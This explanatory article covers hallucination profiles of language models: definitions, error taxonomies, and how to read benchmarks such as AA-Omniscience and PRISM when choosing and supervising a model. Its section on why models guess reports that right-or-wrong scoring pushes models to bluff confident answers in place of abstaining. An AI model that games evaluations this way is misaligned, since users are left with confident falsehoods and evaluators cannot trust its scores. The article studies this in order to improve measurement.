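# Hallucination profiles of language models: measuring which errors a model makes, and using the result to choose and supervise it

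## What a hallucination profile is and what a single score leaves out

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and then writes text such as answers, summaries, letters and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Their text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong. A hallucination is content that a model presents as true without support from the facts or from the material the user supplied. Two models that hallucinate equally often may make different kinds of errors. One may invent court cases, while the other cites real cases but gets the dates and sums of money wrong. A hallucination profile is a table of one system's error rates, listed separately for each kind of error and each task.

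### Facts, documents and silence

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the field's use of the word "hallucination" to 2019 work on machine translation, where it described translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement in a summary that the source document did not support, even if the statement was true. Later, as models answered more questions without a source document, the word also came to cover false statements about the world. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates the two senses as faithfulness and factuality, and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) bases its classification on that distinction.

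A factuality error is a statement that conflicts with facts about the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. A faithfulness error is a statement that conflicts with, or goes beyond, the document the user asked the model to use. For example, a summary says that a company's revenue beat analysts' expectations when the article says it missed them. A sentence can contain one kind of error without the other. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination under the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, even though it is true.

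An error rate means little unless the tester says what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues show this with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would mark that wrong because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies general question answering would mark it right. Liu and colleagues propose that testers always specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Even then, graders can disagree about claims that go beyond the source. In one example, a document explains that the country of Freedonia comes from a Marx Brothers film, and a model adds that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues class that claim as "unknown", but a grader who counts everything beyond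 the document as an error would mark it wrong.

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or admits that it does not know, such as "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday. Sometimes abstaining is the only correct reply, because the question has no answer or leaves out something essential. In other cases an answer exists but the model lacks it. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on rewarding abstention, focuses on these cases. An honest "I don't know" misleads nobody in either case, but published hallucination rates don't always exclude it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed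 uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as SimpleQA, which consists of 4,326 short factual questions. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores, such as the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks into one figure. A configuration is everything that determines a system's behaviour: the model version, its instructions, how much reasoning it does before answering, and whether it can use search or other tools. The same model with and without web search counts as two configurations, and their hallucination rates can differ greatly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, reports an average hallucination rate of 53.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking without search and 38.2% with it.

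### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts, one for each stage of a model's training.

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from more text, but birthdays don't. To analyze errors mathematically, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so anyone can use it as a sorter by choosing a threshold and calling everything above it valid. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting,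 on a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. (The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.) When a fact follows no pattern and never appeared in training, the model has no basis for sorting statements about it or for writing it correctly.

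As a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, the share that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, and it sets a minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

That is a reason to break an error score down by subject, but a weaker reason to expect each model to have its own profile, since models that learn from much the same text should get many of the same facts wrong. Other kinds of error differ more between models. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out in a written chain of reasoning.

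In the second stage developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate, which ought to remove many confident falsehoods. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored works against this. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the expected score is *p* for guessing and zero for "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a blind guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Now suppose the test deducts *L* points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.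 Few tests work this way. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Each model answered the questions twice, once unchanged and once with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure.

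| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The error rate also depends on the denominator. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 21% of all questions but on 57% of those it answered, and either figure could be reported as its "hallucination rate". With the one-sentence instruction added, the gap in wrong answers between the two models shrinks from 56 percentage points to fewer than three. Both models know about equally few of the answers to SimpleQA questions, so most of the original gap came from how readily they answered. A profile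 therefore has to record the instructions as well as the model, because an error rate listed only under "GPT-5-mini" could be off by a factor of almost four.

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, for GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the improvement. We can only infer that developers did reject such improvements and that today's models guess as a result. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer can train a model to abstain even if the leaderboards don't change.

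A model's knowledge and its hallucination rate need separate measurements. If abstentions do not count as hallucinations, even a small model can avoid hallucinating, though it will answer fewer questions. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it must estimate how confident to be in its answer. Some writers hold that hallucination is unavoidable, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relays a proof that any computable language model will fail on some set of questions. That proof allows exactly one correct output for each question, so it counts "I don't know" as a failure when a different answer is required.

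### The table

Each row of a profile is a task, and each column is a type of error. Each cell gives a rate, an interval and the number of answers they are based on. The interval is the range of underlying rates that would fit the sample reasonably well, and it narrows as the sample grows. In the invented example below, two models each wrote 200 research memos with references and 200 financial report summaries with page references. For each model and task, a checker counted how many documents contained at least one bad reference and how many contained at least one wrong number. The intervals are at the 95% level.

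| Model and task | Bad references | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, research memos | 4% (2–8%), n = 200 | 12% (8–17%), n = 200 |
| Model A, report summaries | 8% (5–13%), n = 200 | 16% (12–22%), n = 200 |
| Model B, research memos | 16% (12–22%), n = 200 | 8% (5–13%), n = 200 |
| Model B, report summaries | 12% (8–17%), n = 200 | 4% (2–8%), n = 200 |

Both models have an average error rate of 10% across the four cells, so a leaderboard would show a tie. But one in 25 of Model A's memos has a bad reference, compared with about one in six of Model B's, and the positions are reversed for wrong numbers in summaries. The samples are large enough to support both of these differences, but too small to settle the other two, where the rates are 8% and 12% and the intervals overlap.

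The tie also depends on giving the two tasks equal weight. An office that writes nine memos for every summary would see an average of 8.4% from Model A and 11.6% from Model B.

Real systems can differ in this way. In *HalluHard*, the system with the lowest average hallucination rate had nearly twice the rate of its closest rival on coding. But published results rarely fill a whole table. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) note in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that benchmarks often cover a single task, such as question answering or summarization, so a reader who wants several rows has to combine tests with different rules or run new ones.

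### Whether the differences last

Model A's 4% came from 200 particular memos. It helps someone choose a model only if the rate is similar on the next 200. It might not be for several reasons; for example, new questions on the same subjects may be harder. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed statistical models that can measure this kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and has tried them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks.

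The wording of a question may also matter. Kim and colleagues find that rephrasing a question corrects some wrong answers, while others stay wrong through every paraphrase they tried. A single error rate counts both kinds together. The task may also change, for example from memos to contracts, or the developer may replace the model with a new version. If Model A keeps its advantage on references through most of these changes, the profile describes the model. If the ranking changes each time, the table mostly reflects the tester's choice of questions, and the next buyer would do better to test models on the intended task than to rely on the profile.

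A law firm needs to know which errors a model makes before letting it draft memos, because a partner who trusts a low rate of bad references will check fewer of them. A newsroom that summarizes company results cares more about errors in numbers, and because no benchmark contains the documents it works with, it needs test results that carry over to new material. For a software team, the serious error may be an instruction to install a package that does not exist. The team's models also change version often, and each time it has to decide whether last quarter's measurements still hold or the tests must be rerun.

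## Choosing the categories of error

Before counting errors, the tester has to choose the categories that will form the profile's columns. Researchers built most existing schemes to explain hallucination or to train better models, so a deployer who copies one may end up with columns that don't help to choose or supervise a model.

### Four tests for a category

A category belongs in the profile if it passes four tests. Two graders working separately should assign it to the same errors. It should not overlap another category, or graders will count the same error twice. It should have its own remedy, so that the deployer knows what to change when the rate is high. Its errors should also have their own consequences, so that the deployer knows how much a high rate matters.

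Researchers often measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on a share *p* of answers and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each grader marks 10% of answers as errors. If they marked answers at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both would pass the same ones. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

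Graders can agree closely on a simple distinction. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, two annotators working from verified answers separated confident false claims from wrong answers that admitted doubt. Their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. Sorting errors by type is harder. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, pairs of native speakers reached an average kappa of 0.83, but they were trained first and saw each altered text beside the original. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of text about images, annotators scored 0.42 for agreement on which words were wrong. The score fell to 0.31 when agreement also required choosing the same type of error. The three projects used different material, so their figures cannot be compared with one another, but the drop from 0.42 to 0.31 comes from the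 categories alone.

Categories in a long list tend to overlap. In Cossio's taxonomy, an answer that presents a repealed law as current could count as an incorrect fact, temporal disorientation or a legal inaccuracy. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with 22 types of error, annotators labelled stretches of text instead of whole answers, because one answer can contain both a wrong name and an invented source. This separates two errors in the same answer, but it doesn't help when a single error fits two types. Narrow categories may also contain very few errors. Logical inconsistencies made up 1.1% of the errors in that collection, so a tester who found 100 errors would expect about one to be a logical inconsistency.

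Published schemes neglect the consequences of an error more often than any other criterion. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a way for users to rate a model's reliability, points out that the usual taxonomies describe the text but not its effect on the reader. A cautiously worded error that the reader discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on.

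### What the answer conflicts with

The best-known scheme divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but the two words have changed meaning. In research on summaries, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, and an extrinsic one adds something that the document cannot confirm. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* still defines them that way.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination for models that often answer without any document. A hallucination is extrinsic when "a generation is not consistent with the training data" and the input can neither support nor refute it. It is intrinsic when "a generation is not consistent with the input context", including when the input merely fails to support it.

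The change moves a whole group of errors from one category to the other. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 false statements from summaries and classed 83% as intrinsic, because the model had misread the text, and 17% as extrinsic, because it had added something from outside. Under the HalluLens definitions, all 100 would be intrinsic. Other writers have blurred the terms further. Cossio defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality", and *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much the same wording to HalluLens, although Bang and colleagues deliberately left reality out of their definition. To interpret either term in a benchmark's results, readers need to know which definition the testers used.

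Bang and colleagues chose to judge a model only against what it had access to, not against reality. If a model repeats a mistake from its training data, they call that a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. This distinction may be useful to a developer, since the fault lies in the data. But it makes no difference to someone who acts on a popular myth that the model learned it from the web, so a deployer should count such errors.

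Developers rarely publish their training data, so Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. One of their tests has 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, and another has questions about animals, medicines and products that do not exist. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, declined 57% of the Wikipedia questions and got 27% of the rest wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama treated 7% of the invented names as real, while GPT-4o did so for 42%. Both models are now old, but the two tests are still a good way to find out whether a model makes up answers when it lacks the knowledge.

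The two categories work less well as columns in a profile. A grader with the document at hand can check for intrinsic errors, but nobody outside the developer can check a claim against the actual training data. The categories also overlap. When the model in the earlier example said Freedonia had two million inhabitants, the document did not support the claim, so the error was intrinsic. But nothing in the document refuted the claim, and the training data presumably contain no such figure, so the error was also extrinsic. Errors within each category also vary in severity. For example, "intrinsic" covers both a misspelled name and a wrong dose. The distinction is more useful for deciding whether the grader should check answers on a given task against the supplied document or outside sources.

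### Where the error came from

Ravichander and colleagues also sort errors by their probable origin. They collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models and broke the answers into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can verify separately. For several kinds of false claim, they searched large collections of training text. In a Type A error, the text contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the text contained the false claim, or a claim that was true only in its original context. In a Type C error, the text contained neither, and the model made the claim up.

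The origins of the errors varied with the subject. When Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text (Type A). Of the 29 nonexistent software packages that Llama-3-70B told users to import, 21 appeared somewhere in the text (Type B). Some of these names belonged to files in a programmer's own project, and others to packages no longer in use. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably had no false story to copy.

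A developer can use these findings to decide whether to clean the training data or change how the model learns from it, but they are much less useful to a deployer. Ravichander and colleagues traced the invented packages of eight models, of which only OLMo has public training data. For the others, they searched collections that the developers might have used. Their rules for assigning types also changed with the task. For senators, a Wikipedia article with the right university was enough for Type A, whereas for historical meetings both people's dates of birth and death had to appear alongside their names. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that the types can also overlap, since training text may include both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya.

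Even if the deployer knew exactly where an error came from, they would usually respond the same way. A search of the official package index catches a nonexistent package whether the model copied the name or made it up, and the program fails in either case. The closest an outsider can come to testing an error's origin is to check whether the error persists after rephrasing, as Kim and colleagues did.

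### Which step failed

Wu and colleagues divide errors by the stage of the model's work that went wrong. A knowledge error means that the model learned something false or outdated, and missing knowledge means that it never learned the fact. A reasoning error means that it had the facts but combined them badly, and an instruction error means that it broke an explicit requirement. (They describe the first two as failures of "memory retrieval", by which they mean recall of what the model learned in training and not a search of documents.)

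The PRISM benchmark has 9,448 items, divided into groups that are each designed to test one kind of failure. The items on missing knowledge use private information, fictional entities and news from after most of the models finished training. The items on knowledge errors use common misconceptions and names that are easy to confuse. The reasoning items supply every fact the model needs, and the instruction items combine several demands, such as a word limit and a list of forbidden words.

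The results support keeping a separate column for each category of error. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models since replaced by newer versions, had almost the same average error rate (13.9% and 14.3%). But Gemini's error rate on missing knowledge was twice Claude's (12.8% against 6.4%), while its rate on instructions was about a third lower (10.9% against 15.8%). Across all 24 models, the ranking on knowledge errors correlated at 0.68 with the ranking on reasoning but only 0.26 with the ranking on instructions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

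The same training can also reduce one category of error while increasing others. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its error rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%, but its error rate on instructions rose from 35% to 62% and its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67%. These results come from one small model and one training set, so the effects may differ in size in other models.

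PRISM labels the questions, so graders don't have to classify the errors and can't disagree about them. But the label records what the question was meant to test, which may not be why the answer failed. For example, 642 of the 2,995 reasoning items ask for a summary, and a model can get a summary wrong by adding a false fact from memory. The deployer's own memos have no labels, and working backwards from an error to its cause is difficult. Annotators for *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had to name the step responsible for each hallucination. The paper presents their level of agreement as evidence of how hard this is.

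PRISM's definition of hallucination is also very broad. Wu and colleagues subtract each score from 100% and call the remainder the hallucination rate, so a reply that exceeds a word limit counts as a hallucination even if every statement in it is true. Such a reply takes an editor a minute to fix, which is one more reason to count it separately from false statements.

### What a specialist notices

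General schemes miss distinctions that matter within a field. Programming has its own taxonomy, and *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) presents one for systems that answer questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers. A system searched the papers and passed the relevant sentences to Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model, which wrote the answers. The scientists commented on every answer, then worked with a model developer to label the comments line by line.

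This produced 49 different labels, of which 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone. In three two-hour meetings, the team grouped the labels into 20 error patterns under seven headings: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting and system failures. Almost any outsider would miss some of these errors. For example, when asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave a coherent explanation based on it, but in aeroacoustics BVI stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction".

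To check the schema, the team recruited ten more scientists, who each asked 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers and then went through a list of 34 questions drawn from the schema. In the free round, all ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted a paper, and six mentioned hallucination in general, but no more than three named any specific type. Only one pointed out false citation details, such as a wrong author or journal. With the list, eight pointed them out according to the paper's table, though its text gives only five.

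Some of that increase may come from reading the answers a second time, since no comparison group reread them without the list. But the scientists were experts reading about their own work, and most of them overlooked false citation details until they were asked about them. A low count of bad citations from reviewers without a checklist is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely produces them. The list also left out three types of hallucination that the scientists found in the free round, including invented equations, and working through all 34 questions tired them.

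The schema's main strength is that it links errors to remedies. Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate incorrect answers, which call for checks of citations and numbers, from incomplete ones, which call for more detailed instructions or better extraction of tables and figures. The schema fails the overlap test by design, because graders may apply several labels to one error. In one answer the system wrote *pₓ* where the source paper had *pₐ(x, t)*, and the team uses this mistake as an example of both an incorrect answer and a formatting problem. The team settled its labels through discussion, which doesn't show that independent graders would apply them the same way. The categories also don't indicate how much harm an error does. The team dropped the label "misleading" because it describes a consequence that many kinds of error can have. That reduces overlap, but the deployer has to work out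 separately how much harm each category does.

### A category sheet for a research assistant

Suppose a public health institute wants an assistant that searches a library of papers and writes short memos with references and figures. The institute could use the following sheet.

| Category | Count an error when | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | No paper matches the reference | The title is slightly off, but the authors and topic point to one real paper: count it under wrong details |
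| Wrong reference details | The paper exists, but an author, title, year, journal or identifier is wrong | The memo cites the 2024 online draft of an article that a journal published in 2025: no error |
| Accepted false premise | The memo goes along with a false statement in the user's question | The memo answers as asked but corrects the statement in its last line: no error |
| False report of absence | The memo says that the library or a paper lacks information that it contains | "I could not find a figure" is an abstention; "the paper gives no figure" is an error |
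| Wrong figure | The paper reports the quantity, but the memo gives a different number, unit or date | The paper has 48.6% and the memo says "about half": no error |
| Wrong calculation | The memo copies the figures correctly but derives a wrong result | A rate goes from 10% to 15% and the memo reports "a 5% rise": an error, because the rise is 50%, or 5 percentage points |
| Misattributed claim | The paper exists but does not say what the memo attributes to it | The paper found that two conditions occur together and the memo says that one causes the other: an error |
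| False claim without a source | The memo states something false and cites nothing | The grader cannot settle the claim within ten minutes: record it as unverified, in a separate tally |

For each reference and each atomic claim, graders go down the sheet and stop at the first rule that fits, which settles most overlaps between categories. If a memo reports an infection rate of 12%, the error is a wrong figure when the cited paper reports 21%, and a misattributed claim when the paper never measured infections. Finer scales grade how badly a citation distorts its source, but the institute can start with a yes or no. If a claim rests only on an invented paper, graders count one error, under the reference. The institute should therefore calculate the rate of wrong figures only over figures attributed to real papers. Otherwise a model that invents many references would seem to make fewer mistakes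 with numbers.

The categories need different fixes. A program can correct wrong reference details by looking them up in a library database, but when a reference is invented, somebody has to find new evidence or delete the claim. A calculator tool should prevent most wrong calculations. To catch a misattributed claim, somebody has to read the cited passage. False reports of absence often point to a fault in the search or in how the system reads documents. For example, one scientist in the schema study found that the system wrongly reported no numerical results in a paper that had them in a table on page 8.

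The errors also differ in how much harm they can do. A wrong journal name is embarrassing, while a wrong infection rate could change a vaccination plan, and a false report of absence could lead the institute to pay to repeat an existing study. Omissions can be just as harmful, but they are not hallucinations, so the institute should count them on a separate sheet.

Before comparing models, two graders should separately label the same 50 memos using the sheet. If they often disagree about a category, the institute can rewrite its rule and add the disputed case as a new example. If they still disagree after that, it should merge the category with the most similar one, even if the two differ in remedy or cost.

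## Reading public benchmarks for a particular use

Once the institute has written its category sheet, it can start on a profile before running any tests, because others publish error rates for nearly every model it might buy. They measure those rates with their own questions, instructions and grading rules, so only some of the rates apply to the institute's memos.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a good benchmark to learn on, because it measures how much a model knows separately from how readily it guesses. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the benchmark and scores new models on it as they come out.

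### A test of memory

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics combined. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognized sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and kept the set difficult. The error rates therefore apply to questions that only an expert could answer, and most users will see lower rates.

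In this benchmark, models answer from memory, without documents or search. They are told to answer briefly and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The SimpleQA experiment showed how much such wording matters, so a company that tells its assistant to always answer should expect more guessing than this benchmark shows.

A judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, labels each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without a reference table, that counts as an abstention. The grading is strict enough in places that "1.5" is treated as incorrect when the right software version is "1.5.0", according to the judge's instructions.

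If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the three published measures are:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero, and so does a model that abstains on every question. At launch, a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth out of 36.

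### One set of answers, several error rates

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. It tells the reader how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one, so it measures bluffing. It doesn't say how many wrong answers a user will see. To find the share of all questions that a model got wrong, multiply the hallucination rate by the share it did not get right:

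share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, so each failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (0.81 × 0.61). Grok 4's rate was 64%, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. The table adds two Claude models from Anthropic, with figures from the paper and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the final one leaves out partly correct answers, which the published rates don't show separately.

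| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch. Yet when it did commit itself to an answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5, which had one of the highest. Haiku is a small model that knew few of the facts, so although it abstained on most questions, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone who wants an assistant that knows when to search should look at the hallucination rate, and Jackson and colleagues suggest models like Haiku for that purpose. Someone who will read the answers and act on them should look at the last column.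 (The announcement gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one paragraph and 26% in another. The paper has 26%.)

The AA-Omniscience formula gives 25% when applied to GPT-5-mini's answers to the plain SimpleQA questions, a third possible "hallucination rate" besides the earlier 21% and 57%.

The leaders at launch also differed by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A law firm and a hospital could reasonably have picked different models from these results, but only as a first guess, because the best overall score was just 4.8, so the top models were close together, and each domain has on average only a sixth of the questions.

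### The standings in late 2026

By November 2026 every model in that table was out of date, and Artificial Analysis had released a revised question set. At the start of that month, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a different leader for each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

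All three can be the right choice, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which assumes that an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. Jackson and colleagues wondered whether that was too harsh and suggested half a point as an alternative. For a vaccination plan, even one point is surely too lenient. Readers can set their own penalty *L* and calculate accuracy − *L* × share wrong, in percentage points.

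The next table does this for four models at their top published settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for the Gemini models and for Claude Opus 5.5. The other entries come from subtracting the net score from accuracy, which gives the share of questions answered wrongly.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | *L* = 0.1 | *L* = 1 (net score) | *L* = 10 |
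|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2.1% | 48 | 46 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4.6% | 58 | 54 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 63 | 48 | −105 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 66 | 46 | −152 |

Someone brainstorming quiz questions, who will check each answer anyway, loses little from an error and does best with Fable 5.1. Carbon does best when a wrong answer counts as much as a correct one, and Argon does best when a wrong answer counts ten times as much. The two Gemini models break even when a wrong answer counts about four times as much, because Carbon gives ten more correct answers per hundred questions than Argon and about two and a half more wrong ones. An office that can roughly estimate how much its errors matter can use this to choose between them, although in late October Google was offering both models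 only to selected users.

A newer model can have a higher hallucination rate and still make fewer errors. On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put its hallucination rate at 59%, against 50% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Suppose the old model had failed to give a correct answer to 40% of questions and the new one to 33%. The share wrong would then have slipped from 20% to 19.5% while the hallucination rate rose by nine points. To see whether a model has got worse, a reader needs its accuracy as well. (By that date Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.)

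Some gaps in the standings are too small to rely on. The revised benchmark has 3,000 questions, so each net score in the table has an interval of up to three points either way, and the order of Opus 5.5 (48) and Fable 5.1 (46) could easily be chance. The gap between Argon's 4% and Carbon's 11% could not easily be chance, since their intervals are only one to two points either way. Jackson and colleagues justify running each test only once by noting that scores hardly moved when they ran it ten times on a sample of models. This shows that a model answers the same questions in much the same way each time, but not how it would do on different questions.

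### Where did 4.2% come from?

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 13, 2026) reported that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported 11%. A buyer who finds a conflict like this should check whether both figures refer to the same model and use the same denominator.

Unless Artificial Analysis revised Carbon's score in early November, Voss probably gave Carbon the result of the other Gemini model, Argon. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, which matches Argon's 48% accuracy and 4% rate. Measuring Carbon's errors as a share of all questions doesn't quite account for the 4.2%. That share is about 4.6%, and a reporter could fairly call it a hallucination rate, but even the most favourable rounding of the published percentages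 only brings it down to 4.4%.

Voss was not the only one to mix up the two. The Tom's Hardware headline on Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was less than half of Carbon's. An institute that made the same mistake and chose Carbon for its 4.2% would get wrong answers to about 7% of the hard questions the model attempted.

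Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions, a figure from AA-Omniscience by way of Stanford's AI Index. If 22% is the benchmark's hallucination rate, the model was wrong on considerably fewer than 22% of the questions. If it answered 50% correctly, for instance, it would have been wrong on 11%.

### Tests with and without a document

AA-Omniscience measures how a model answers from memory. The institute's assistant will be given papers, so tests that supply a document are closer to its work. The best known is the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools. Each model summarizes a set of documents, and a program trained to detect unsupported statements checks each summary against its source. The leaderboard reports the share of summaries flagged for faithfulness errors.

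Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has four parts, which cover recall from memory, the use of search, questions about images, and answers based on a long document. In the document part, called Grounding, judge models first reject answers that don't properly address the request, then check the rest against the text. The first step prevents a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing to avoid unsupported claims. Vectara's error rate has no such check on usefulness, so it favors terse summaries over full ones. FACTS reports the share of acceptable answers, and the remaining share isn't a hallucination rate because it also includes answers that were merely unhelpful.

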